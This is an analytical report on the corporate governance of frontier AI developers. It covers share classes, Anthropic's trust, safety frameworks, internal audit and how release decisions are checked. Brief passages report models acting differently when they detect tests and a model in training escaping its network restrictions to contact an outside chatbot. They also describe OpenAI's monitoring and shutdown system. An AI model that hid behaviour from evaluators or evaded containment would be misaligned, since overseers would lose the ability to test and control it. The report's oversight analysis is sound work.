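In a letter at the front of Anthropic's prospectus, the founders tell investors that the company held back its most capable model until it had built satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, contrasts this with SpaceX's June 2026 prospectus, which promoted its chatbot's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes as giving users more flexibility. Anthropic also warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that the company doubts whether the whole insurance industry could cover the worst incident.

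Warnings like these have legal force because investors can sue over a false or misleading statement of an important fact in a prospectus. They also help Anthropic, because a shareholder who bought after reading that the company gives up revenue for safety will struggle to claim that a later delay was a surprise. The warnings may help in Delaware courts too, since Anthropic's public investors could read about its public benefit purpose, the trust and the founders' votes before buying shares. eBay, by contrast, had invested in craigslist when it was organized as an ordinary company.

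The prospectus also creates new legal risks for the company. In their letter, the founders make a factual claim about why Anthropic withheld a model. If the real reason had been a shortage of computing capacity, investors who lost money might have a legal claim. Companies can also face legal trouble for describing a danger as hypothetical after it has happened, which gives their lawyers a reason to disclose incidents. According to Gadinis, Anthropic admits that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test and that it doesn't monitor all of its deployments.

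An auditor can therefore treat the prospectus as a more reliable source than a blog post. But the prospectus doesn't oblige directors to be cautious next time, and investors can sue over it only if it misled them. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic understated both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. If he is right, the company has less legal protection for an expensive delay than it could have had.

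### Protection from investors, or power for the founders

The argument for the structure is that it lets directors accept a falling share price. As Gadinis explains the argument, a board majority elected by the trust is largely shielded from the market and could put the public first "quite comfortably". No activist investor can threaten to replace these directors. Broadly similar arrangements are common. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, so having fewer votes has not obviously hurt investors.

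But those figures measure shareholder returns, so an auditor can't use them to judge whether founders with secure control are more careful. Popular AI raises the opposite concern, that the structure concentrates decisions about safety and acceptable uses in a small group. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the choice of five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The same could be said of the seven founders, whom neither the public nor the trust can remove from Founder LLC by an ordinary vote.

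Both descriptions are accurate, and which one matters depends on who wants to hurry. If investors push for an early launch and the founders resist, the share classes work well. If the founders want the launch, perhaps because they believe a less careful rival will otherwise win, only the trust can oppose them, and the founders may be able to overrule it with their employees' help. The founders have commercial reasons to hurry that don't come from shareholders. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central plan is to use AI to improve its own AI, and the company expects to lose to competitors if that plan fails.

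The structure also leaves the company's financiers with considerable leverage. Rijo found in the exhibits that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out. A delay that reduced revenue might cost Anthropic some of this money, but outsiders can't tell how close the company is to missing the targets.

Anthropic could probably afford a short delay. Mowshowitz puts its cash at about $131 billion and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. Losing that entire quarter's revenue would use up about an eighth of the cash, and delaying one model would cost far less. A longer slowdown would be harder to afford because the company has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Sharma suggests that before every launch, boards ask their finance chief to model the effects of a 90-day delay, including the effect on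 staff pay. An auditor could ask whether Anthropic's board has ever seen such a calculation.

### Can the trust stop a release?

Published accounts of the trust's power conflict. The Wall Street Journal reported that the trust can block important decisions. But Anthropic states in its prospectus, as Popular AI notes, that neither the trust nor its trustees have authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Most releases would seem to fall under one of those two categories.

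The trustees do have a direct say in one situation. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, normally leaves the final judgement on a model's risks to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. But when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create similar dangers anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. This gives the trust something close to a veto over the excuse that a company in a race is most likely to use. However, the rule is in a company policy and not the charter, and somebody has to decide whether a particular case relies "heavily" on the argument. The trustees also reportedly had a part in the decision on Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first released only selectively.

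In other cases the trustees have to work through the board, so the trust is better suited to replacing a board that has been careless for a year than to stopping an imminent launch. Suppose the trustees learn that management will launch a dangerous model in four days. They could ask their directors to intervene. If those directors refused, the trustees would have to agree among themselves, find replacements, elect them and hope that the new directors called a meeting in time.

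Sharma asks how Anthropic would resolve a disagreement between management, the board and the trust, and who ensures the required approvals come before launch. The documents also leave open what happens if the trustees need technical staff to check a risk report. The best evidence would be the trustees' minutes, which could show whether they have ever asked for a delay and what management did next. The trust doesn't have to make public filings, so outsiders may never see the minutes.

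## Developers controlled by founders or ordinary shareholders

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no mission guardian. SpaceX is included because it bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2026. All three sell shares to the public, but public shareholders can't outvote the founders. One or two people may therefore decide whether one of these companies holds back a dangerous model.

### Who holds the votes

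Alphabet's founders keep control through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while the public's Class A shares carry one. Larry Page has 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3%, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Together they control the company, but if they disagreed, the other shareholders, with 47.3%, would decide. Alphabet pays its employees in Class C shares, which have no votes.

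Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, has 60.8% of the shareholder votes, according to the company's *Proxy Statement* (2026). The directors could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could vote them out at the next annual election.

Musk is even more secure at SpaceX. In May 2026, investingLive (2026) put his share of the votes at 85.1%. Fortune (2026) described a letter in which a group of investors had calculated 79%, with 42% of the equity. The letter seems to predate SpaceX's public filing, which may explain the difference. Only Class B shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and they could not do so without his vote.

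Musk could also keep control after selling much of his stake. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, he can elect a majority of the board as long as he has most of the Class B votes, even if he no longer has most of the votes overall. Anthropic gave a similar right to its trust rather than to a founder.

### Committees and release decisions

Alphabet's full board is responsible for AI risk. In October 2025 it added a Risk and Compliance Committee, which covers legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, including those related to AI "as needed". The committee's three members, who also make up the Audit Committee, all work in finance or corporate management. The committee met once in 2025. John Hennessy, the computer scientist who chairs the board, is not a member, though any director may attend its meetings.

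Managers seem to make the release decisions. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves new models. Some Alphabet directors sit on a separate council on artificial general intelligence, but it only makes recommendations.

Meta divides oversight between two committees that it created in June 2025. The audit and privacy committee oversees product compliance with the rules, including those for generative AI, and met five times that year. The risk and strategy committee, which advises on balancing growth against risk, met twice. If a model broke no rule but could help someone build a weapon, it might not be clear which committee should review it.

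Meta's risk and strategy committee includes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Dana White, who runs the Ultimate Fighting Championship. Meta counts Andreessen as independent, although in 2025 it bought an AI start-up in which his firm owned a stake.

Meta has stricter arrangements for privacy. An order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, requires the members of Meta's audit and privacy committee to be independent and an outside assessor to review the company's privacy practices every two years. A regulator can therefore require internal checks at a company even when nobody can outvote its founder, but this order doesn't cover the dangers of AI models.

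In the first version of its safety framework, from February 2025, Meta left release decisions to an unnamed leadership team. In April 2026 it replaced that version with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it called "significantly updated and more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). An auditor should check whether the new framework names the people who approve a release and whether it gives the board any part in the decision.

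SpaceX, like Anthropic, is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, so it needs neither a mostly independent board nor an independent pay committee. It still needs an independent audit committee, but Nasdaq requires that committee to oversee the accounts, not AI. In August 2025, before SpaceX acquired it, xAI published a risk policy that made "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers, such as cyberattacks. That responsibility doesn't necessarily include the authority to stop a launch, and any risk owner who tried to stop one would be opposing managers who answer to Musk.

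### How xAI gave up its public benefit status

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a public benefit corporation (PBC). By May 2024 the company had dropped this status, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. The change became widely known only when CNBC reported it in August 2025.

Nothing with similar legal force seems to have replaced it. The risk policy is a company document that managers can rewrite. The practical loss may be small, because a PBC's public benefit purpose is hard to enforce. But an auditor should note how easily xAI's owners removed the commitment, whereas OpenAI would need its nonprofit's approval to change its mission.

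### Why the state of incorporation matters

Shareholders' rights depend on where a company is incorporated, not where it has its offices. Blue Bell, the ice cream maker, is based in Texas, but a shareholder sued under Delaware law because the company is incorporated there. Alphabet and Meta are also Delaware companies. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) states that the company is a Texas corporation.

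In Delaware, someone with a single share can usually sue directors on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit. Texas lets companies set a minimum holding for these suits of up to 3% of the shares. SpaceX has adopted the full 3%, so a plaintiff would need $30 billion in shares for every $1 trillion the company is worth.

The plaintiff would also have to prove more, because Texas protects directors from liability unless they committed fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law, or acted beyond the company's legal powers. A shareholder who accused directors of neglecting their duty to monitor safety would probably have to show that the neglect was deliberate.

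SpaceX's bylaws send disputes to the Texas Business Court or, failing that, to arbitration, and they bar class actions. Arbitration is usually private, so auditors would lose public court proceedings as a source of evidence. For example, the public knows what OpenAI's chairman thinks of the nonprofit's role because he testified in open court.

Derivative suits have had some effect at founder-controlled companies in Delaware. Meta's shareholders alleged that directors had failed to oversee Zuckerberg's handling of user data, and the case settled for $190 million. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a page by investors on a responsible investment network's website, calls it the second-largest settlement of its kind. Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee also came from a lawsuit. Reuters reported in June 2025 that Alphabet had agreed to create such a committee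 to settle shareholders' claims over its antitrust record.

### What shareholders asked for

Shareholders can also put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, although boards are usually free to ignore the result. In June 2026 a Canadian church pension plan asked Alphabet to make its Audit Committee formally responsible for overseeing AI. The pension plan complained that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committees' duties in October 2025. Alphabet replied that the whole board already oversaw AI and had "unmatched expertise". The proposal got 3.7% of the vote.

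The table shows how shareholders voted in 2026 and how the results might look without the founders' votes. The Alphabet figures come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis that excludes all Class B shares and assumes their owners voted with the board. The Meta results come from corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. The adjusted figures for Meta are minimums. Zuckerberg's votes leave 39.2% for everyone else, so 10.2% support overall means at least 26% among the others.

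| Proposal | Support | Estimated support without founders' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: make a board committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet: report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: report on oversight of data used for AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Meta: report on oversight of data used for AI | 10.2% | At least 26% |
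| Meta: equal votes for all shares | 26.5% | At least 68% |

Founder control clearly decided the votes on equal voting rights but probably not those on AI, since Alphabet's outside shareholders rejected all three AI proposals in the table by wide margins. The proposal on board oversight received the least support from them. Some may have believed the board's assurances, while others may not have wanted anything that could slow the company down.

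The founders' votes may still affect which proposals shareholders can bring next. A US company can generally leave a proposal off the ballot for a few years if fewer than 5% of votes supported it last time. The proposal on board oversight of AI fell below that threshold, but would have exceeded it without the Class B votes.

Such proposals will be rarer at SpaceX, which has opted into a stricter Texas rule. To submit one, shareholders must hold $1 million in shares or 3% of the company, and must canvass the owners of at least 67% of the votes. Musk has so many votes that nobody could reach 67% without canvassing him.

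### Chinese developers

The leading Chinese developers have no known mission guardian either, and outsiders know less about them. Liang Wenfeng founded and controls both DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of. Moonshot, like DeepSeek, is private, and its investors include Alibaba. Alibaba is listed in New York and Hong Kong and publishes annual reports, but a partnership of its senior figures nominates most of the directors. At ByteDance, which owns TikTok, a fund linked to the Chinese government has held 1% of an important subsidiary, with the right to appoint a director. Private companies don't have to publish anything like a proxy statement, so an auditor without inside access can't tell whether their boards have ever discussed a model's risks.

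### Can a founder afford to put safety first?

A founder with most of the votes can accept a falling share price, as can the directors whom Anthropic's trust elects. Meta defends its share classes by arguing that they let the board and managers focus on the long term.

Zuckerberg has used this freedom to fund Reality Labs, the unit that makes virtual reality headsets and smart glasses and earns far less than it spends. Meta spent about $21 billion on it in 2025, or 18% of the company's costs. The three-month delay in the earlier invented example would cost $900 million, about 1% of Meta's operating profit that year. Alphabet and Meta can pay for such a delay from their advertising businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic may have to explain it to the investors they depend on for funding.

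But Zuckerberg spent that money on a project he believed in. The same votes would protect him if he released a model over his safety staff's objections, and "Move Fast" is the first of Meta's published core values. The law is also neutral between haste and caution. Texas law makes it as hard for an investor to sue Musk's board over an expensive delay as over recklessness. Delaware's business judgment rule also gives Alphabet's and Meta's directors wide freedom to choose either course.

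Critics of founder control therefore have the better argument on whether a safeguard exists. A founder's good intentions may protect the public for years, but nobody can enforce them, and they may not last if the founder's views change or the shares pass to someone else. But giving outside shareholders control wouldn't necessarily make these companies safer. Nearly nine-tenths of Alphabet's outside votes were against the proposal on AI oversight, and dispersed shareholders can put more pressure on a board to raise profits.

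### What public filings reveal

Public companies have to disclose enough about who controls them for an auditor to learn each founder's share of the votes, who sits on each committee and how often it met, and which directors do business with the company.

Outsiders can also test some of the companies' claims about safety. Alphabet told shareholders that it leads the industry in disclosure, and cited its model cards, which are short reports on a model's abilities and safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 without a model card, apparently violating its promises to governments. Google published the card some weeks later. For every model since then, an auditor could compare the release date with the date the card was published.

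The filings are less useful for understanding how people make decisions. Companies write them for investors, so they can leave out what they consider unimportant to the share price. SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained that SpaceX's filing didn't mention the departure of xAI co-founders after the acquisition, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Paperwork Draws Disclosure Scrutiny* (2026). An auditor assessing xAI would want to know who left, why, and who took over their safety responsibilities.

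A count of meetings doesn't show what directors discussed, either. Alphabet launched Gemini 3, then its most capable model, in November 2025, a month after creating the Risk and Compliance Committee. The minutes of the committee's only meeting that year would show whether its members discussed the model and, if so, whether that was before the launch.

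## How release decisions are made and checked inside the company

Directors meet only a few times a year, so employees do most of the work of assessing whether a model is safe to release. They choose the tests, interpret the results and write the reports that executives and committees read. Their main guide is the company's safety framework, a written policy on which model capabilities are dangerous, which safeguards those capabilities require and who decides.

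### The three lines model

Many companies, especially banks, divide responsibility for risk into three "lines". The first line is the people who take risks as part of running the business, such as a bank's lending staff. The second line is the specialists who advise and monitor them and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. It stays out of daily operations and reports to the board instead of the chief executive.

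At an AI developer, the first line includes the researchers who train models and the product teams that launch them. Safety specialists belong in the second line, but developers don't always keep them separate. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and given the work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. If so, the people who test for dangerous capabilities have a different manager from the people who have to meet launch dates. An auditor would still ask who Jain reports to and who sets her budget.

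Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives several of these roles to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, oversees how the company carries out the policy, interprets it, and proposes changes to it. The officer also receives reports of possible violations, which could concern decisions the officer approved.

### The case for internal audit

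Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that developers should add internal audit as the third line. Directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer can tell the board how dangerous a model is, but an internal auditor can tell the board whether that assessment is reliable, for instance by reporting flaws in how the danger was measured.

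Schuett gives several reasons why a developer's own tests might mislead its board. Staff may never have tested for a particular capability, or the model may behave differently outside the laboratory. The people who built the model often help test it, and they want to release it. A model might also behave well only because it has detected the test. Internal auditors could examine how staff choose the tests, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge lenient interpretations. They could also hire outside experts to try to breach the company's security.

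The auditors would also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. Pausing a model is so expensive that the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that their safeguards are good enough. Schuett therefore wants auditors to attend meetings, interview staff and read internal documents. Employees could also bring the auditors concerns too sensitive to discuss outside the company, and the auditors could take them straight to the board.

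Schuett concedes that internal audit has drawbacks. Researchers may find the auditors annoying and bureaucratic, and serious findings could delay a release by weeks or months. Executives often find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent of them. Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, and there is no established method yet for this kind of audit. He sees these problems as reasons to add outside auditors, and eventually a legal requirement, but not to do without an internal team.

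The evidence from other industries is encouraging but limited. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but well-run companies may be more likely to pay for good auditors. Fraud also tends to leave a trail of transactions, which an auditor would not have for a test that nobody thought of running. An internal auditor's power also depends on the board that receives the report, and at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg can vote out the directors.

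When Schuett revised the article in 2024, he found no public sign that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind had an internal audit function, though he warned that they might have one without announcing it. He also notes that most listed companies use the three lines model, so Alphabet and Meta very probably employ internal auditors. But internal auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance and may never look at a company's tests for biological weapons risks.

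Anthropic has committed to some of the same work, with regular internal reviews of how it implements its policy and, about once a year, an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures. The policy doesn't specify who does the internal reviews or whether the results go to the board. To find out whether any developer has a working third line, an auditor could ask for the last internal audit report on AI safety and the names of the directors who received it.

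### From test to launch at OpenAI

OpenAI's main rules are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. It deals only with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In biology, for example, a High model could help someone with basic training create a known threat, while a Critical model could help an expert create a dangerous new one.

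A release decision under this framework has four main steps:

1. Staff test the model and write a Capabilities Report on whether it has crossed a threshold. A Safeguards Report describes the protections and the evidence that they work.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews both reports. As OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy.
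3. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, so it can overrule the group's "no".
4. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees these decisions and can halt the release.

The committee therefore matters most when leadership has rejected a warning from the advisory group. An auditor should check whether the committee automatically hears about every such disagreement or has to ask. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, gave a partial answer in court. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), he testified that the committee had formally requested two delays and had many times asked for information or more data "prior to final review". This suggests the committee reviews at least some models before launch and its members don't simply accept the first report they get.

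The strictest rule in the framework applies to Critical models. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but OpenAI itself writes that standard. The rule began to matter in practice in September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach Critical, because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. An auditor would compare the date when OpenAI adopted the standard with the dates when it was training Astra. Early drafts of the standard might also show whether staff based it on the danger or on the safeguards they already had.

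### Safety reviews before the public launch

In November 2026 OpenAI added checks at earlier stages, which it described in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarised that document in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model now moves through research, use by employees and public release, and must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move.

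The review before employees start using a model is particularly important because that is when the model leaves its isolated test environment and can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. A process that checked models only before public release could miss the danger of this access. The advisory group "may" check the decisions at each stage, and the SSC oversees them. An auditor would want to know who makes the decision when the advisory group isn't involved.

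OpenAI also wants structured safety documentation to be required before any of its most advanced models continues reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), as it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026. Ideally this would be a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. The team that wants to continue training would then have to show that the model is safe enough, rather than leaving a worried employee to show that it's dangerous, as might happen without a safety case.

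OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, and that September it was still writing the rules for them. In November it said it would stop training or hold back a release if the evidence fell short. How much this changes depends on who judges the evidence. If the leaders who want the model released also judge it, a safety case could make the report longer without changing their decision.

OpenAI has built a central system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds, whether or not the researchers included an off switch in their own programs, but someone has to give the order first. On 20 September 2026, a model in training got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the work.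 An auditor should find out what happened in that time and who had the authority to act.

### From Risk Report to launch at Anthropic

Anthropic's procedure centres on a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Its experts draft the report, which covers the dangers of its models, the safeguards, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Other employees then look for weaknesses, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on the report and any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. They do not have to send the report and the employees' criticisms to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) until they have approved the report.

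Either of the two could presumably refuse to approve a report, but the policy doesn't explain what happens if they disagree. It also doesn't specify who can appoint or dismiss the officer. If the chief executive can do both, the officer's power to refuse is weaker than it looks. The board could overrule them both, since it can replace the chief executive, but it may not see the report until after they have decided.

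The board and the trust must, however, approve any report that relies heavily on the risks from competitors' models. But Anthropic doesn't publish a full Risk Report with every new model. When it releases a model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors, it publishes a separate analysis, which the policy doesn't clearly require the board and the trust to approve. An auditor should check how the company handles a launch between two Risk Reports, when the comparison with competitors may matter most.

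Outside experts may not see the report before a decision. Anthropic has to commission an outside review only if a model could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and the company has also removed important information from the public report. The trust can request a review in other cases. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Their criticism could therefore come too late to affect the current decision, though it might improve the next one.

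### Anthropic's promise to stop

Before February 2026, Anthropic had a much firmer rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptably low. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

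Anthropic dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy on 24 February. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member wrote that the company should not be tying itself "to the mast".

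A promise to stop is most useful when a company has the most to lose by stopping, which is when competitors are close behind. Anthropic has kept its freedom to continue in that situation. It acknowledges in the new policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before the promise had been tested.

Anthropic can reply that a promise it would break under pressure gives the public false comfort, and that the new policy at least requires it to explain its reasoning. The company also says it would "strongly consider" pausing if safety required it. The old rule was never fully objective, since Anthropic decided for itself which safeguards were adequate, but an auditor could still check whether the company had the required safeguards and, if it didn't, whether it had stopped. Auditors have lost that useful test, because the company may now continue without the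 safeguards and still comply with its policy.

Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. The first promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and the second doesn't apply if even one competitor with such a model has not contained the risk. Because several companies are developing similar models, Anthropic may rarely have to delay a model under either promise.

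### Who can loosen the rules

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trust can object but has no veto. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice.

Between February and July 2026, Anthropic issued five versions of the policy, strengthening some parts and loosening others. In April, the trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Since July, Anthropic no longer has to share the complete Risk Report with everyone who has regular clearance, but must share it with at least 200 employees. The company cited its growth and the need to protect very sensitive information. The change may be sensible, but fewer people can now notice a misleading omission.

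An earlier change shows how a company can respond to a breach by changing the rule. In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) lists ways it fell short during the policy's first year. One round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. The company then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the old deadline led to rushed tests. The reason is plausible, and the company deserves credit for reporting such a small breach, but an auditor who checked only against the new deadline would miss it.

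OpenAI's advisory group can recommend changes to the Preparedness Framework, and the SSC's contractual approval right might let it block one. In the April 2025 version, the company dropped persuasion as a risk category because it didn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reasoning "entirely unpersuasive". He pointed out that the previous version had covered a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

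The same version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025). Both companies can therefore cite a competitor's behaviour as a reason to accept more risk. Anthropic has the clearer check, since its executives need approval from the board and the trust to rely heavily on this argument.

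### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks. The new framework has a narrower purpose but covers much smaller disasters.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
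|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own rules for the most serious risks | Compliance with laws on advanced AI |
| Harm it covers | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
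| Models | Not tied to the laws' computing thresholds | Models the laws cover, once released and in some cases during internal use |
| When risk is too high | No release at High without adequate safeguards; development stops at Critical until OpenAI has specified the safeguards | No release without further safeguards |

Suppose OpenAI's experts think a model could help someone carry out an attack that would kill 200 people. That death toll is far below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm but well above the threshold in the legal document. An auditor who read only the Preparedness Framework, which is better known, could wrongly conclude that OpenAI had no rule for such a model.

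The law also brought back a risk similar to persuasion, which OpenAI had dropped a year earlier. One of the four risks in the new framework is harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference. The coverage is limited, because OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and prefers to monitor for manipulation after release. But the company can't remove this category as freely as it dropped persuasion, since regulators may object.

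OpenAI reviews the legal framework at least once a year. The head of Safety Systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel are among those who can propose changes, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. An auditor should check whether the same people approve changes to both documents. If not, the two sets of rules could become inconsistent, and staff might follow whichever is more convenient.

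### How concerns reach the board

Anthropic's employees can report a possible breach of the policy anonymously. They have a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. The company promises to protect people from retaliation, and it can't use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

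The board receives a quarterly summary of these reports, including those that proved unfounded, and must be told promptly about any confirmed breach that creates a serious safety risk. These rules are good as written but may leave a gap. The chief executive and the officer approve the Risk Reports together, but the policy guarantees access to a director only for complaints about the officer. An auditor should check whether Anthropic's separate policy on reporting and retaliation gives the same guarantee for complaints about the chief executive.

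At OpenAI, any employee can propose that the company publicly disclose a safety incident. This lets staff raise incidents that managers might prefer to ignore. If people disagree about disclosure, the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders, makes the final decision.

A reporting channel helps only if employees recognise that something is worth reporting. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious activity on 27 June but saw no need to stop the test. The company began treating it as a security incident on 5 July, after an internal service became unstable and shut down. A rule against retaliation would not have shortened those eight days if the staff sincerely thought nothing was wrong. They needed someone with the time and authority to question their judgement.

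### Pay and independence

Anthropic treats a financial interest in the company as a threat to outside reviewers' judgement, so the people who review a Risk Report, and their superiors, may not have one. The policy has no similar rule for the employees who draft the report or the executives who approve it, although they have the most influence over a release. They could hardly meet such a rule, because the company pays its staff partly in shares.

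A developer can't easily avoid paying people in shares, but it can avoid setting bonuses that make the problem worse. An auditor should compare the bonus targets of the executives who approve releases, the product teams and the safety staff. A safety team whose bonus depends on launching by a certain date has a reason to finish its tests quickly. Paying people for good safety results can also backfire, because employees might report fewer incidents to protect their bonuses. It would be safer to reward things like completing tests on time and reporting problems early.

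A safety team also isn't independent if the head of a product division decides its bonuses, whatever the organisation chart looks like. Listed companies have to publish how they pay their top executives, which should make Anthropic's executive pay easier to check. But the people who run the tests are usually too junior to appear in those disclosures.

### Comparing the procedure with the record

A written procedure shows who must sign a decision, but not whether that person read the evidence or felt free to refuse. Anthropic's yearly outside review is similarly limited because it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The company could hold every required meeting, pass the review and still release a model based on a poor test.

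An auditor with access to the company could learn more from a few difficult releases than from the whole framework. At OpenAI, the most useful cases would be those where the advisory group recommended against a release or was divided. At Anthropic, the auditor could compare employees' written criticisms of a Risk Report with the version the chief executive approved. If the criticisms led to more tests or a later launch, the review had some effect. If every report was approved unchanged and on schedule, the models may all have been safe, or the reviewers may have learned that objecting was pointless. Interviews with people who objected, including some who have since left, would help the auditor tell which explanation is right.

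## What boards did when safety and commercial interests met

The best evidence of how a developer's safeguards work comes from decisions in which safety and money conflicted, but the public knows of only a few. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive and then had to take him back. OpenAI's safety committee also asked for delays to two models, and the company paused training twice after models being tested escaped their restrictions. Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model and refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models.

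### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit voted to dismiss Altman. They were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The other two directors were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The four did not need investors' permission, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

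The directors publicly said little more than that Altman had not been consistently candid. Testimony in Elon Musk's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI has since explained part of their complaint in more detail. McCauley testified that Altman had fostered a "culture of lying" and had been dishonest about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo, a model from November 2023. Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released it without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, testified that a board cannot accept such conduct if the allegation is true.

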